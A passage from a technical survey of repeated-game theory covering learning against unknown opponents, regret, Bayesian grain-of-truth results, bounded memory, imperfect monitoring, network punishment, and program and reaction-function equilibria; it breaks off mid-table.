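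A column player can also randomise just once, by drawing a program before the first round. *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) studies a row player who knows the probability of facing each of several finite automata, but not which one the opponent has picked. Although each possible opponent is simple, no polynomial-time method finds the best automaton to play against the mixture, or even checks whether a given one is best. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time if the number of automata the opponent may be choosing from is known in advance.

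## Responding to an opponent whose strategy is unknown

Ben-Porath's row player knew how likely each opposing automaton was. A player without this knowledge has to learn the opponent's strategy during the game, and every experiment may change what the opponent does later. An opponent who doesn't randomise can't punish an experiment in a trivial game, but in a non-trivial game one wrong move can reduce the player's payoffs for the rest of the game.

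### Forgiving and vengeful opponents

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied a player with no computing limits who faces a strongly connected finite automaton, meaning one that the player can move from any state to any other. Tit-for-tat is strongly connected because one cooperation always returns it to its cooperative state, but grim trigger is not, because once it starts defecting it never stops. Gilboa and Samet proved that the unlimited player has a single strategy that is a best response to every strongly connected automaton. Early experiments don't lower the player's limit-of-means payoff, and against these opponents they never prevent the player from reaching a better outcome later.

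Responding well to every strategy can be a disadvantage, because a weaker player can exploit it through what Gilboa and Samet call "blackmail". Suppose an automaton in the Prisoner's Dilemma repeats the cycle C, C, D, D, D as long as the row player cooperates. The row player then averages 1.2 and the automaton's owner 3.6. If the row player defects, the automaton defects for 25 rounds and restarts the cycle. The most profitable defection comes in the second round and yields 3 + 4 + 25 = 32 over 27 rounds, or about 1.19 per round. The row player therefore does best by cooperating throughout, despite the unequal payoffs. In zero-sum games, the unlimited player has the advantage and can hold any finite automaton to its maxmin, which is −1 in Matching Pennies.

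Fortnow and Whang call a strategy vengeful if it may penalise a player forever for an early action. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give a game in which no strategy can be a best response to two such opponents at once:

| Alice's payoff | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **a2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

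One possible Bob plays b1 until Alice plays a2, then b3 forever. The other plays b2 until Alice plays a1, then b3 forever. Alice could average 2 against either if she knew which one she faced. But whichever action she plays first would make one of them switch to b3 forever, and she averages only 1 against that one. If she tosses a coin to choose her first action, she can expect to average 1.5 against each.

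Fortnow and Whang therefore weaken the requirement by allowing a grace period. A strategy is eventually optimal against an opponent if, for some number k, it does at least as well as every strategy that makes the same moves in the first k rounds. Alice can meet this standard against both Bobs with a grace period of one round. Fortnow and Whang prove that one computable strategy is eventually optimal against every finite automaton, including vengeful ones. The strategy first tries to steer the automaton into a group of strongly connected states that the automaton can't leave, and then plays like Gilboa and Samet's player.

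Mistakes made during the grace period don't count against a player, even if they lower its payoff permanently. For example, a player who defects against grim trigger in the first round and forever after is eventually optimal with an average payoff of 1, although cooperation would have earned 3.

### A password in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Even a forgiving automaton can take a very long time to work out. Fortnow and Whang describe one with n states that defects until the row player has played a secret password of n − 1 moves. It then cooperates as long as the row player defects. If the row player cooperates, it goes back to waiting for the password. The best reply is to play the password and then defect forever, which gives an average payoff of 4.

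This automaton is strongly connected, so a player can recover from any mistake. But it responds to every wrong guess with the same defection, so the player learns only that the guess was wrong. There are 2^(n−1) possible passwords, and each round completes at most one new sequence of the right length. Under any strategy, at least one password is still untried after 2^(n−1) rounds. With 21 states, that means more than a million rounds at a payoff of at most 1.

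Limit-of-means payoffs do not reflect this loss, so Fortnow and Whang also count how many rounds pass before a strategy's average payoff comes close to its long-run value and stays there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in every non-trivial two-by-two game, this number must grow exponentially with the number of states. With discounting, the loss lowers the payoff itself. If δ = 0.99, a player who knows a 20-move password earns at least 4 · 0.99^20, or about 3.27. A player who has to search can earn practically 1 if the password is among the last they try.

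### Why Matching Pennies is easier

In Matching Pennies, the row player only has to predict the automaton's next action, and a wrong prediction loses one round. If computing time doesn't matter, the player can limit these losses by listing all n-state automata, keeping those consistent with play so far, and matching the action that most of them would play next. Each loss then eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. Each state has one of two actions, and one of n next states for each of the row player's two actions, so there are at most 2^n · n^(2n) automata. The player therefore loses at most n + 2n log₂ n rounds, which is 205 rounds for 21 states.

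Working through such a list takes exponential time. Fortnow and Whang's strategy avoids the list and needs only polynomial time and polynomially many rounds:

1. The player repeats a fixed test sequence and uses the automaton's responses to guess which state it is in.
2. For each response, the player builds a winning continuation one move at a time. The player shows heads, and if this loses, writes down tails for next time.
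3. If a continuation that used to win now loses, two different states must have produced the same response. The player adds the continuation to the test sequence, which separates them. This happens at most n(n − 1)/2 times, once for each pair of states.
4. When a continuation has grown to about n² moves, the automaton must be going round a cycle, and the player repeats the winning moves forever.

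A player who doesn't know n starts with a guess of 2 and doubles it whenever the method fails.

The two games differ even more when the opponent can use any polynomial-time strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no program can even come close to a best response against some of these strategies, but in Matching Pennies one computable strategy is a best response to all of them. The player goes through a list of all polynomial-time strategies, assuming that the opponent is using the first until that assumption leads to a loss, then the second, and so on. After finitely many losses, the player reaches an entry that never leads to another loss. The number of losses may be enormous, since it depends on the opponent's place in the list.

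The argument works only for a set of strategies that a program can list, and no program can list exactly the strategies that always halt. Even in Matching Pennies, no deterministic program can succeed against every computable opponent, because an opponent can run the player's program and show the other side of the coin every time.

Randomising opponents are another exception, since the coin-tossing automaton described earlier has no optimal reply even in Matching Pennies. Fortnow and Whang leave open whether every coin-tossing automaton has at least an eventually optimal reply.

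Loftin and Oliehoek show that forgiveness doesn't remove the problem if the opponent randomises. Alice and Bob each choose one of N actions, and Alice gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The game is trivial for Alice by the pure minmax, but Bob can hold her to 1/N by choosing at random. They consider only forgiving strategies for Bob, meaning that if Alice commits to an action forever, her long-run average depends on that action but not on what happened before. Even so, for every learning algorithm Alice could use, Bob has a forgiving strategy against which she earns less than the best fixed action would have earned.

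If Alice's algorithm eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has probably settled. After that, he matches her only when her previous action was one she was unlikely to settle on. If her algorithm never stops switching, Bob responds to each switch by playing at random for longer than she is likely to wait, and would match her only after that. With ten actions, Alice's loss per round can be close to 0.8 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. An algorithm that decides at random whether to settle can still lose about 0.32 per round. For such algorithms, Bob's strategy may be uncomputable, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program can succeed against all computable Bobs of this type.

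### Guarantees without identifying the opponent

A player can secure a reasonable payoff without ever working out the opponent's strategy. The usual standard is external regret, which compares the player's total payoff with that of the best single action in hindsight, keeping the opponents' actions as they were:

regret after T rounds = max over a of Σ_t [u_i(a, a_-i,t) − u_i(a_i,t, a_-i,t)]

A strategy has no regret if its regret per round tends to at most zero, whatever the opponents do. Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, credit David Blackwell and James Hannan with designing the first such strategies in the 1950s.

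Such strategies have to randomise. In Matching Pennies, an opponent who predicts each action of a deterministic rule can win every round, so the player averages −1. But the opponent must have shown one side at least half the time, and always playing that side would have averaged at least 0.

One method that works is to soften fictitious play, a learning rule in which players best-respond to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. In Fudenberg and Levine's *Consistency and cautious fictitious play* (1995), the probability of each action is proportional to exp(κ · u), where u is the action's average payoff against those frequencies. Suppose the opponent has shown heads 60% of the time. Heads would have averaged 0.2 and tails −0.2, so with κ = 5 the player shows heads with probability 0.88. A larger κ brings the rule closer to an exact best response but makes the player easier to predict.

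The opponent's actions up to round T have some frequencies q, and the best fixed action against them earns max over a of u_i(a, q) per round. By definition, this is at least the mixed minmax. A player without regret does about as well as this best fixed action, so their long-run average is at least the mixed minmax. Drawing from a maxmin strategy every round guarantees the same amount, but a player without regret also takes advantage of weak opponents. In matching pennies, if the opponent always shows heads, a player who tosses a coin each round averages 0, while a player without regret averages 1 in the long run.

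With several opponents, the frequencies describe their joint actions, which may be correlated even if the opponents have no shared coin. The guarantee is therefore only the correlated minmax, the threshold that Halpern and colleagues use. In the three-player game with actions a and b, suppose the opponents alternate between both choosing 0 and both choosing 1. Either fixed action averages 1/2, so a player can average 1/2 without regret, which is below the mixed minmax of 3/4. A player who noticed the pattern would earn 1 every round.

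Fudenberg and Levine address this weakness by sorting rounds into categories, for example by the opponent's previous move, and requiring no regret within each category. A player in Matching Pennies then has to win almost every round against an opponent who alternates between heads and tails. The method works as long as the number of categories grows slowly enough.

### Rewards that low regret misses

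External regret keeps the opponent's actions fixed, so it doesn't count how the opponent would have responded to different play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, D is dominant, so a player who always defects never has any regret. Fudenberg and Levine point out that such a player would earn much more against tit-for-tat by cooperating. With the payoffs used here, cooperating raises the average payoff from 1 to 3. Sorting rounds into categories doesn't help, because D is better in every category.

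When both players use tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each earns 3 per round, but external regret grows by 1 per round because defecting would have earned 4 against the same cooperative moves. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for a different measure. If both players minimise external regret, they end up defecting.

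Policy regret instead compares the player's payoff with what a fixed action would have earned if the opponent had responded to it all along. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, show that a player sometimes can't keep both kinds of regret low. In their example, the payoff depends on the player's last three actions:

- If the previous two were the same, repeating them earns 1/2 and switching earns 1.
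- If the previous two were different, every action earns 0.

A player who always repeats one action earns 1/2 per round and has no policy regret. But the player would have earned 1 by switching in any single round, so external regret grows by 1/2 per round. To avoid external regret, the player must switch so often that they earn 0 in almost every round.

Policy regret can be kept low if the opponent remembers only the player's last m actions. The player can then try each action in blocks much longer than m and see how the opponent's play settles. This doesn't work against grim trigger, because a single defection changes its play permanently. Arora and colleagues also prove that if both players use no-regret algorithms whose choices depend little on recent play, neither has policy regret. But such opponents hardly react to a change in behaviour, so the player has little to gain by trying to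 influence them.

Liu and colleagues measure regret against a comparison strategy that can respond to history and change over time. They show that a player can keep this regret low only if there are limits on how much the comparison strategy changes and on the memories of both sides. Players who all use the paper's algorithms can learn certain subgame-perfect equilibria, and in experiments with the Stag Hunt they reached more cooperative outcomes. A player can always secure the minmax, but these methods need assumptions about the opponent to earn more.

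### Predicting and optimising at the same time

Bayesian players make such assumptions explicitly. Each starts with beliefs about the opponent's strategy, updates them after every round, and plays a best response to them. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that both players learn to predict the course of play if each gives positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy, a condition they call a grain of truth. Play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the discounted repeated game.

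No beliefs let a player learn to predict every possible strategy. An opponent with two actions, for example, can always take the one the player considers less likely. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, therefore asks only that players learn to predict play when each uses a strategy from their own "conventional" set, such as all strategies below some level of complexity. Each player should also have a conventional best response to their beliefs.

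Nachbar proves that the two requirements can't hold for both players if the conventional sets are neutral. Neutrality roughly means that the sets don't depend on payoffs, treat players and actions alike, and contain simple variants of their members. For every randomising strategy, the sets must also include a deterministic strategy that the randomising one could turn out to play.

Suppose a deterministic strategy s is conventional for the row player in Matching Pennies. By neutrality, the column player's set includes a variant that always shows the opposite of s. If the row player could learn to predict that variant, they would expect to lose a dollar in every round by playing s, whereas tossing a coin would average 0. So s can't be a best response to any beliefs that allow this prediction. Randomising doesn't help, because a randomising strategy is optimal only if every deterministic strategy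 it might play is optimal too.

In Nachbar's smallest example, each player of Matching Pennies believes that the other either tosses a coin every round, always shows heads, or always shows tails. The best reply is to watch the first round and then assume that the opponent will keep repeating that action. But this reply isn't one of the three strategies. If both players show heads in the first round, the row player may show heads from then on while the column player shows tails. The row player then loses every later round and has to conclude that the column player is tossing a coin that keeps landing on tails.

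The theorem covers stage games in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, if the players are impatient enough. For patient players, Nachbar adds a condition. Each of a player's actions falls furthest short of the best reply against some action of the opponent, and the player's payoff from that pair of actions must be below the mixed minmax. Matching Pennies and Rock-Paper-Scissors meet this condition. The Stag Hunt doesn't, because hunting hare falls furthest short when the other player hunts stag, and it still earns 2, more than the minmax of 1. A patient hunter might therefore accept this payoff in the hope of more later.

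The theorem doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where D is dominant. For that game, Kalai and Lehrer found a small set of strategies that works. Each strategy plays grim trigger until some chosen round and then defects forever. Once anybody has defected, every strategy in the set defects, so defecting is the best reply. Before that, the only decision is when to stop cooperating, and the set includes a strategy for every possible choice.

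### A larger set with a grain of truth

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) constructs a much larger set, which contains every computable strategy and also best responses to beliefs about the set itself. Players who simulate each other never finish, because each simulation contains another. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this by giving all programs access to a reflective oracle, which answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program consults the same oracle.

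A program could try to defeat the oracle by asking whether the program itself is more likely than not to show heads, then doing the opposite. The oracle may randomise when the true probability equals the one in the question. Here it answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program shows heads half the time and both answers are acceptable.

This randomness also lets the construction avoid Nachbar's result. The set contains a strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to choose differently from the t-th program whenever that program is deterministic, so no deterministic strategy in the set can always agree with a choice that this strategy might make. The set therefore violates the last part of neutrality.

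Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over this set, who know the repeated game and discount future payoffs, almost surely come to play approximately as in some Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, very impatient players end up tossing nearly fair coins. But the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach or limit how long convergence takes. By the folk theorem, patient players may have many equilibria, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both permanent defection and permanent cooperation are consistent with their result.

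A second theorem covers players who don't know the game or even that they have opponents. They use Thompson sampling: they draw a possible environment according to their current beliefs, play optimally for it for a while, and then draw again. The probability that each player is playing close to a best response tends to 1. This standard compares a player only with what it can still achieve after the moves already made. As with Fortnow and Whang's grace period, a player who has set off grim trigger can therefore meet it by defecting forever.

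The strategies are limit-computable, which is weaker than computable. A program can approximate their action probabilities ever more closely, but there may be no way to tell how close the approximation is. All players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might suit partly cooperative groups, such as members of a common culture.

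## Settings with a different threshold: limited memory, hidden actions and readable programs

In the folk theorems, the minmax is the lower threshold for payoffs because a punished player remembers every round, sees every action and can best-respond to the punishers' current probabilities. A player who forgets, or who sees less than the punishers do, may respond less well. Binding commitments can also change the threshold, because they let a punisher react to a deviation in the same round.

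### Small machines

A player can secure an average of 0 in Matching Pennies by tossing a coin every round. Work on limited memory usually rules this out by letting players randomise only once, before the first round, when they draw a deterministic strategy that fits in their memory. An opponent who finds the pattern in that strategy can exploit it for the rest of the game.

Gilboa and Samet showed that an unlimited player can do this to any finite automaton, but a large enough automaton can too. Suppose the row player draws an automaton with n states. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman describes a larger automaton for the column player that guesses the row player's next n actions at random and plays the winning reply to each. If an action differs from the guess, the column player's automaton guesses again. If all n actions match, the row player's automaton must have returned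 to a state it was in during those rounds, because it has only n states and gets the same reply whenever it repeats an action. The column player's automaton then guesses which round that was. If it is right, it repeats its replies from that round onward forever, and the row player loses every round.

Each guess succeeds with probability at least 1/(n · 2ⁿ), so the column player needs enough states to make many guesses. About two billion states are enough for a 99% chance of success against a 20-state automaton. In any two-player game, an opponent can push the player's payoff down to the pure maxmin if the size of the opponent's automaton grows exponentially with n at a fast enough rate.

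A smaller size advantage barely helps the opponent. Ben-Porath proved that the row player can still secure nearly the mixed minmax if the logarithm of the opponent's size grows more slowly than n. The row player tosses n coins before the game and repeats the resulting sequence forever. Each state of the opponent's automaton determines one way of responding over the next n rounds. The probability that any given way of responding wins noticeably more than half of those rounds falls exponentially with n, so an opponent without exponentially many states is unlikely to have one that does.

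These differences in size don't matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the pure maxmin equals the minmax. A player can secure that payoff with a single state, by always defecting.

### How much memory secures the minmax

A fixed memory is eventually too small against an opponent who remembers everything. In *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall*, Neyman and Okada (2009) asked how fast a player's set of strategies must grow to prevent this. Let ψ(t) be the number of the player's available strategies that an opponent could tell apart within the first t rounds. If log₂ ψ(t) grows more slowly than t, the opponent can hold the player to the pure maxmin in the long run.

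The proof uses the same kind of counting that limited a learner's losses against an unknown automaton in Matching Pennies. The opponent always predicts the action that most of the remaining strategies would take and plays the most harmful reply to it. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of those strategies, so over a stretch ending in round t the opponent can be wrong at most log₂ ψ(t) times.

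If ψ(t) grows like 2^(γt), the player has about γ bits of unpredictability per round. The standard measure of unpredictability is entropy:

H(s_i) = −Σ s_i(a) · log₂ s_i(a), summed over the player's actions a

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, while a coin that lands heads 11% of the time has half a bit. Let U(γ) be the most that a player can secure in a single round with a mixed action of entropy at most γ:

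U(γ) = max over s_i with H(s_i) ≤ γ of min over a_-i of u_i(s_i, a_-i)

U(0) is the pure maxmin, and for large enough γ, U(γ) is the mixed minmax. A player may do better by using more randomness in some rounds than in others. The bound on the long-run payoff is therefore cav U(γ), where cav U is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below U.

In Matching Pennies, a player with half a bit per round could toss the 11% coin every time. This secures only −0.78, because the opponent bets on tails. The player does better by tossing a fair coin in half of the rounds and playing predictably in the rest, which secures an average of −1/2. The formula gives cav U(γ) = γ − 1 for γ up to 1, so −1/2 is also the most that any set of strategies with this growth rate can secure. Neyman and Okada prove that in every game some set of strategies with the right growth rate reaches the bound.

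The same result applies to a player who remembers only the last κ(t) rounds when choosing an action in round t. In a two-by-two game, the last k rounds have 4^k possible histories. If κ(t) stays below half of log₂ t by a fixed proportion, both 4^κ(t) and log₂ ψ(t) grow more slowly than t, so the player can secure only the pure maxmin.

A somewhat longer memory is enough for the mixed minmax. It has to exceed K · log₂ t by a fixed proportion, with

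K = 2 / |log₂ ζ|

where ζ is the largest probability that a maxmin strategy gives to any single action. For a fair coin, ζ is 1/2 and K is 2. At round one million, log₂ t is about 20, so a player of Matching Pennies who follows this schedule remembers slightly more than 40 rounds out of a million. One who remembers fewer than 10 at that point, and keeps to the same proportion of log₂ t, ends up at −1.

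The player draws an endless sequence of coin tosses before the game and needs this memory to work out from their last k actions which toss comes next. Two stretches of k tosses are identical with probability 2^−k, and the first t rounds contain about t²/2 pairs of stretches, so repeats become unlikely once k is larger than 2 log₂ t. Repeats are more common with a biased coin. In Harsanyi's game, the row player's maxmin strategy plays Bottom three quarters of the time, so K is about 4.8, and the same calculation gives a memory of 96 rounds at round one million. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, K is only about 1.3.

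If both players' memories grow at a large enough multiple of log t, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as in the ordinary folk theorem with the mixed minmax. The players begin by repeating one pair of actions. Once their memories are long enough to recognise a deviation and keep up the punishment, they start the cycle that gives the intended average payoffs.

### Coordinating through a short memory

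With two punishers, a short memory can hurt the victim in another way. Gossner and Hörner (2006), in *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game equal to …*, tell a story that fits the earlier three-player game with actions a and b. Two lovers each go to a bridge or a cottage, and a duenna, or chaperone, watches one of the two places. The lovers meet only if they choose the same place and she watches the other. If her payoff is 0 when they meet and 1 when they don't, then, as in the earlier game, the lovers can hold her to 3/4 with separate coins, 1/2 with a shared coin and 1 without randomising.

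Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, study such games when players remember only a fixed number of rounds and randomise only before the start. Suppose each lover remembers k rounds and the duenna remembers m. If all three remembered everything, the duenna would know everything both lovers had seen, so they could never share a secret, and their next actions would be independent given the whole history. But if the duenna forgets, the lovers can coordinate without her knowing how. For example, they can play approximately as if repeatedly following a random list of 2k meeting places. If m is less than 2k, the duenna never remembers enough of their actions to notice the repetition, and each meeting place looks to her as if the lovers had just chosen it together at random.

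She can counter them, because she remembers her own actions too. By watching the two places in a certain pattern, she can store information about what the lovers did before her memory of them began. But the lovers see the pattern and might use it to coordinate even better. The main difficulty in the proof was finding a strategy that lets her exploit their forgetfulness without helping them coordinate.

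The result limits the coordination to roughly k/m per round. The lovers can carry only about k rounds' worth of shared secrets, and this has to last for the m rounds that the duenna can remember. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and all memories are long, she can secure the mixed minmax minus at most

2 · √(ln|A| · k/m)

and an arbitrarily small error, where |A| is the number of action profiles. The duenna game has eight profiles. With that number, the formula allows for the whole drop from 3/4 to 1/2 until the duenna's memory is about 133 times as long as the lovers'. It is therefore mainly useful for showing what happens when one memory grows much faster than the other.

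An earlier theorem by Peretz shows that no fixed multiple of the punishers' memory is long enough to protect the victim in every game. The construction adds copies of one of a punisher's actions to any three-player game. The copies don't change the payoffs, so the stage-game thresholds stay the same, but choosing between them gives the punishers more ways to coordinate. With enough copies, the punishers can hold the victim close to the correlated minmax even if the victim's memory is, say, a thousand times as long as theirs.

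For long memories, the results for a victim who remembers at least as much as the punishers are:

| Victim's memory compared with the punishers' | Victim's floor | Duenna's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed multiple | Near the correlated minmax, given enough copies of an action | 1/2 |
| Grows faster than any multiple, but less than exponentially | Mixed minmax | 3/4 |
| Exponentially longer | Pure minmax | 1 |

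In the last row, the victim remembers enough to work out which strategies the punishers drew and then predict their actions. Once the floor is known, a folk theorem follows by the usual argument. In a long game, every feasible payoff profile above the players' floors is close to an approximate equilibrium payoff.

### Hidden actions and shared signals

Players with perfect memories can also share secrets if they don't all see the same things. In a game with imperfect monitoring, each player sees a signal that depends on everyone's actions, not the actions themselves. Capitaine and colleagues' statistical tests dealt with deviations that such signals can hide. The signals can also lower the threshold below the mixed minmax, but only with three or more players. This can happen even if players see almost everything.

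Gossner and Hörner show this with several versions of the duenna game:

- Everyone almost always learns the correct actions, but the lovers' reports come in two versions, and both lovers nearly always get the same version. They go to the bridge after one version and to the cottage after the other.
- The duenna sees every action, and the lovers see each other's. Their reports about the duenna are pure noise, but both receive the same noise, so they can use it as a shared coin.
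- Everyone sees only whether the lovers chose the same place. Each lover knows their own choice and can work out the other's, while the duenna can't tell which of them went where.

In the last version, the lovers can toss separate coins in odd rounds and use what they learn to choose a common place in even rounds. They meet with probability 1/4 in odd rounds and 1/2 in even rounds, so the duenna averages 5/8. They could do even better by keeping the same place forever. In this model the duenna doesn't see her own payoff either, so she would never find out where they were, and her average would fall to 1/2.

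Even a very weak connection between signals may be enough if the lovers are patient. Suppose that in each round, with the same small probability, a light comes on that both lovers see and the duenna does not. They learn almost nothing from a single round, since the light is usually off, but they can count how often it comes on over a long period. The count is above its expected value about half the time, so they can use it as a fair shared coin to choose a meeting place for the rest of the game. For any fixed discount factor, this stops working once the light is rare enough, because the lovers would have to wait too long.

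The mixed minmax remains the floor if each player sees the others as acting independently. More exactly, Gossner and Hörner's condition is that, given what the victim learned in a round, each opponent's information, including their own action, is statistically independent of the other opponents' information. This must hold whatever independent probabilities the players used to choose their actions. Perfect monitoring satisfies the condition because all players learn the same thing.

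A weaker condition is also enough. The victim may be able to make the opponents' information look independent by deliberately blurring its own information. Suppose each of two punishers sees red or blue, and the victim sees one of two equally likely signals. After one signal, both punishers see red with probability 5/9, both see blue with probability 0, and each of the two mixed combinations has probability 2/9. After the other signal, the probabilities are the same with red and blue swapped. The punishers' colours are not independent after either signal.

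Now suppose the victim replaces their own signal with the other one with probability 1/5 and forgets which they really saw. If the resulting blurred signal is the first one, both punishers saw red with probability 4/9, both saw blue with probability 1/9, and each mixed combination still has probability 2/9. These are the probabilities of two independent draws with a 2/3 chance of red. The punishers' actions are therefore independent given the blurred signal, no matter how they use their colours, so a victim who best-responds to that signal earns at least the mixed minmax.

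For a single round in which players receive signals before choosing, this weaker condition is both necessary and sufficient. If no amount of blurring makes the punishers' signals independent, the punishers can use them to push the victim below the mixed minmax in some payoff matrix. For repeated games, Gossner and Hörner prove only that the condition is sufficient. They also show that the floor stays close to the mixed minmax, for every discount factor, if the signals are nearly independent and the victim's signals are informative enough to distinguish the opponents' actions statistically. The duenna game with the light does not meet the second requirement, because the duenna sees nothing.

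A lower floor isn't necessarily bad for the players, because it allows harsher punishments, which may support efficient outcomes that the players couldn't otherwise achieve. Gossner and Hörner leave open how to calculate the floor in general when it is below the mixed minmax.

### Players in a network

Punishers also have to find out whom to punish. Benso considers players on a network who see only their neighbours' actions. They can send free messages to any group of neighbours, but everyone in the group gets the same message. Each player's payoff may depend on everyone's actions, including actions the player can't see.

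If the network is 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected when any one player is removed, patient players can sustain every feasible profile that gives each player strictly more than the mixed minmax, provided that the set of such profiles has full dimension. The equilibrium is perfect Bayesian, which means that players act optimally given their beliefs about what they haven't seen. Jérôme Renault and Tristan Tomala had already shown that in any other network this folk theorem fails for some payoffs.

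A ring is 2-connected, but a line and a star are not. In a star with several outer players, only the centre sees what an outer player does. If the centre reports a deviation, the others can't check the report, and if the centre says nothing, they never learn of the deviation. In a 2-connected network with at least three players, any two of them lie on a common ring, so news can travel between them by two separate routes, and a single liar can block or falsify only one.

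Benso's protocol uses the second route to expose lies:

1. Every message contains a random number that only the sender's neighbours receive. The number serves as a key.
2. If a neighbour knows that the message is false, they send the key round the network as evidence. Otherwise they send a different random number.
3. A player who hears of a deviation compares the key that came with the report with the numbers that arrive by other routes. If one of them matches, the report was a lie.
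4. A player believes a report only after hearing it many times from the same neighbour without receiving a matching key.

Players who are not the sender's neighbours don't know the key, so they can't invent evidence against an honest sender. At least one more player learns of a real deviation in each block of rounds. If the longest ring in the network has r players, everyone knows after at most 1 + (r − 3)(2r − 3) rounds, which is 28 for a ring of six. The players then punish the deviator and reward the punishers, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's equilibrium. The delay makes deviating slightly more attractive, but its effect disappears as δ approaches 1. The protocol assumes that at most one player deviates at a time.

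The theorem uses the mixed minmax, but players who can exchange private messages can hold another player below it. If all three players in the duenna game could message one another, the lovers could agree privately in every round on the next meeting place and hold the duenna close to 1/2. This also works in larger 2-connected networks, because the punishers stay connected without the victim and can pass random numbers among themselves. The theorem therefore covers only some of the payoffs that players can sustain, and it leaves out the lowest.

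### Programs that read each other

When players can read each other's programs, they can respond to each other even in a one-round game, where there are no past actions to respond to. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other programs before it chooses an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

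When both players use this program, the texts match and both get 3. If one player changes the program in any way, the other program defects, so the deviator gets at most 1. The punishment applies in the same round, unlike under grim trigger, so a deviator gains nothing before being punished and the players don't need to be patient. The threat also doesn't have to be one its owner would want to carry out later. In the costly punishment game, a program could strike even though striking hurts its owner.

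For any number of players, the program lists each player's part in the agreed outcome and, for each possible deviator, the mixed actions that hold that player to the minmax. If one player's program differs from the rest, the others play the actions listed against that player. Tennenholtz proves that the equilibrium payoffs are the feasible ones that give each player at least the mixed minmax.

"Feasible" has a narrower meaning in this theorem than in repeated games, because the players must randomise independently. In the concert game, Ann and Bob can get (3, 1) or (1, 3), but not the (2, 2) that they would average by taking turns. If their expected payoffs are equal, they get at most 1 each. Players who can correlate their choices could toss one coin to decide who hears Led Zeppelin, for an expected payoff of 2 each. According to Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation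 Time*, Kalai and colleagues used a more general kind of commitment device to prove a folk theorem that also covers correlated play. Their paper appeared in 2010.

With three or more players, the mixed minmax is the right threshold only because Tennenholtz's programs do little more than compare texts. If the lovers' programs could also compute the probabilities that the duenna's program would use, both could send their owners to the place she was less likely to watch. This would hold her payoff to 1/2 without a shared coin, since both programs would compute the same answer from the same text.

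When programs compare texts to decide whether to cooperate, one extra space is enough to make two cooperative programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call equilibria that rely on this comparison "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, and study programs that run the opponent's program instead. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simple one in 2019 that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise does what the opponent's program would do against it. When two such programs simulate each other, each level of simulation ends the chain with probability ε, so they eventually stop and cooperate.

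Against this program, an opponent who always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε on average. Cooperation gives 3, so it remains an equilibrium for any ε up to 2/3. Programs of this type are more robust, but Cooper and colleagues show that in other games they can't reach all of Tennenholtz's payoffs without shared random numbers.

### Commitments that react to actions

There are infinitely many programs even for a two-by-two game. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, use a much simpler kind of commitment, the reaction function, which gives a player's action for each combination of the other players' actions. In a two-by-two game, each player has only four reaction functions: always the first action, always the second, match the opponent, or do the opposite. Gudmundsson and Hougaard have in mind contracts on a blockchain,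 which nobody can change after publication and which can hold deposits to pay for whatever they commit a player to do.

An outcome is consistent with the players' commitments if each player's action is the one their reaction function prescribes. If both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma commit to matching, (C, C) and (D, D) are both consistent. Both players prefer (C, C), so Gudmundsson and Hougaard take it as the result. If one player instead commits to D, (D, D) is the only consistent outcome and that player gets 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and matching is the only way to support it.

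In other two-player games, a "promise and threat" replaces the trigger strategy. Each player promises to play their part of the chosen outcome if the opponent plays theirs, and threatens to play the action that hurts the opponent most if not. These strategies support an outcome exactly when the outcome gives both players at least their pure maxmin.

The threshold is lower than in repeated play with pure strategies because the order of moves is reversed. With reaction functions, a deviator has to choose an action first, and the punisher is committed to the most harmful reply to that action. The deviator can therefore secure at most the pure maxmin.

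In Matching Pennies, the pure maxmin is −1 for both players, so every cell of the matrix is an equilibrium outcome. For example, the row player can commit to heads while the column player commits to showing the opposite of whatever the row player shows. The row player then loses a dollar, but would also lose by committing to tails. By contrast, repeated play with pure strategies has no equilibrium in this game.

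The same effect occurs in Harsanyi's game, where the players' interests are only partly opposed. The pure maxmin is 1 for both players, so reaction functions support (Top, Left), with payoffs 3 and 1, and (Bottom, Left), with payoffs 1 and 4. Neither pair of payoffs is an equilibrium payoff with programs or in repeated play, because each gives one player less than the mixed minmax.

For patient players in the repeated games, the equilibrium payoffs compare as follows:

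| Type of play | Floor | Matching Pennies | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeated, pure strategies** | Pure minmax | None | Region up to (3, 3) |
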